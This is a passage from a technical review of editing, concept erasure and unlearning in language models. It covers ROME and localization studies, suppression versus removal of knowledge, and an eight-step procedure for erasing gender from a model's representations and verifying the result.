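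Wang and Reid saw this when they tried to change a concept's value instead of deleting it. They replaced the concept's component with that of another concept and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, this worked in 38 percent of 192 trials when they held the new value through all the remaining passes, but in only 21 percent when they held it in the second pass alone. In the failed second-pass trials, the new answer typically rose to 7th place among all tokens by the end of that pass, then fell to 44th while the original answer returned to first.

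Swapping the concept in the fourth pass alone worked in 25 percent of trials. Later passes can undo an earlier edit, but none remained to undo this one. It failed instead because the original answer was already in first place and the swap typically raised the new one only to 11th.

Changing the source of the information may work better than changing its result. Huginn, another looped model, runs four layers 16 times and receives the encoded prompt again each time. When Wang and Reid replaced that input with the encoding of a different prompt, the final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at the 12th repetition. An ordinary transformer has no such repeated input, but its attention heads can read from earlier tokens again, and an edit to only the last token leaves those sources unchanged.

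Further training can also undo an edit. Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear model that keeps training after a projection has removed a concept. The projection blocks the original directions completely, so the model can regain the concept only in other directions.

### Does locating a fact tell us where to edit it?

The obvious way to edit a fact is to find where the model stores it and change it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer answered "France". They then restored the original MLP outputs around one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They edited the fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model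 gives a chosen false answer.

The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the location of the fact raised this to just 94.8 percent.

Those figures partly reflect how easy the task was. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, so little variation was left for a fact's location to explain. But location was hardly more useful in harder cases. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, it never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variance.

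Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers store, much as the push to −3 overrode the second copy of y. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored the fact where the researcher edited it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where this evidence looks strong but the localization is clearly wrong. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the best layer to edit is the same for most facts, which suggests that the choice depends more on the model and the method than on where the model keeps a particular fact.

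Two later studies of unlearning avoided doubt about where the knowledge was stored by choosing the location in advance. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about invented authors by updating only a random 10 percent of the vectors that the MLPs write to the residual stream. They then made the models unlearn those facts by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent. With four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting these facts and keeping other knowledge was about the same in both cases.

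Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the personal details of invented people into chosen weights. One unlearning method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as an oracle method that could change only those weights. But the size and direction of SimNPO's changes hardly distinguished the chosen weights from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. They then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and prompted them for the erased details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, though SimNPO protected phone and driving licence numbers equally well.

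Both sets of results make sense if the location of the edited weights matters little for silencing a fact but more for removing it permanently. The evidence that it matters more for permanent removal is still thin, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A fairer test would use the oracle's objective to train only a random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their methods, and then try to recover the facts.

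*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that suppressing knowledge differs from removing it. The researchers found that existing unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge while the model runs and barely change the weight vectors that encode it. Deleting those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

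### A procedure for an edit

Suppose we want a language model to ignore a person's gender when it infers their profession from a short biography. To check that it does, we have to test its behaviour as well as its activations.

1. Estimate the write direction. Collect biographies of women and men with the same mix of professions, and compute the difference of means at the layer to edit. Then repeat the estimate on separate halves of the data. In Gemma-2-2B, Henry found a cosine of only 0.76 between two such estimates, and ablating the estimated direction left the concepts as readable as before on new texts. Good agreement shows that there is enough data, but the direction may still include something else that differs between the groups.

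2. Make the edit at every token that might carry gender, for example with LEACE. When editing several layers, start with the earliest and estimate each new direction after the previous edit. (To change a value instead, replace the component with its average for the other value.) Check that the code reads and edits the same vector. At Pythia's last layer, Jiang discovered that the probe read activations after a normalization step while the ablation changed them before it.

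3. Train a new linear probe on new biographies, both at the edited layer and at later ones. If it succeeds at the edited layer, the edit has failed. If it succeeds only later, the model has rewritten gender after the edit. If it fails everywhere, gender is no longer linearly readable at the layers and tokens tested, but the model might still use it.

4. Train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations. Success shows that the model's later layers might be able to recover gender, though not that they do. Failure is only moderate evidence of removal, because a larger network or more data might succeed.

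5. Repeat the edit with random directions, matching both their number and the size of the change they cause. Use plenty of them. Ten random directions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, while the 500 that Jiang used allow one of 0.002. If the real edit has a much larger effect, general disturbance doesn't explain it. A property that correlates with gender still could, so it also helps to delete a different real property, such as age, for comparison.

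6. Test the behaviour directly. Change "she" to "he" in each biography and measure how much the predicted professions change, before and after the edit. If the difference disappears, the model has stopped using that cue in these texts, even if a probe can still read gender. It may still use gender in other formats, so include both open and multiple-choice questions.

7. Look for side effects, one layer at a time. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased three concepts from each layer of BERT and ran 11 checks on whether the effects were specific to the erased concept, of which 8 passed. Averages over layers can mislead. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one reasoning task from 59 to 45.7 percent, yet averaged over the deeper layers the erasure slightly improved performance on that task. A set of tests like this can reveal damage, but it can't rule out damage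 to abilities that nobody tested.

8. If the edit changes the weights permanently, fine-tune the model on related material and repeat the tests. When the aim is to erase facts, this material has to leave out the facts themselves. Otherwise the model may simply learn them again, and their return wouldn't show that anything had survived the edit.
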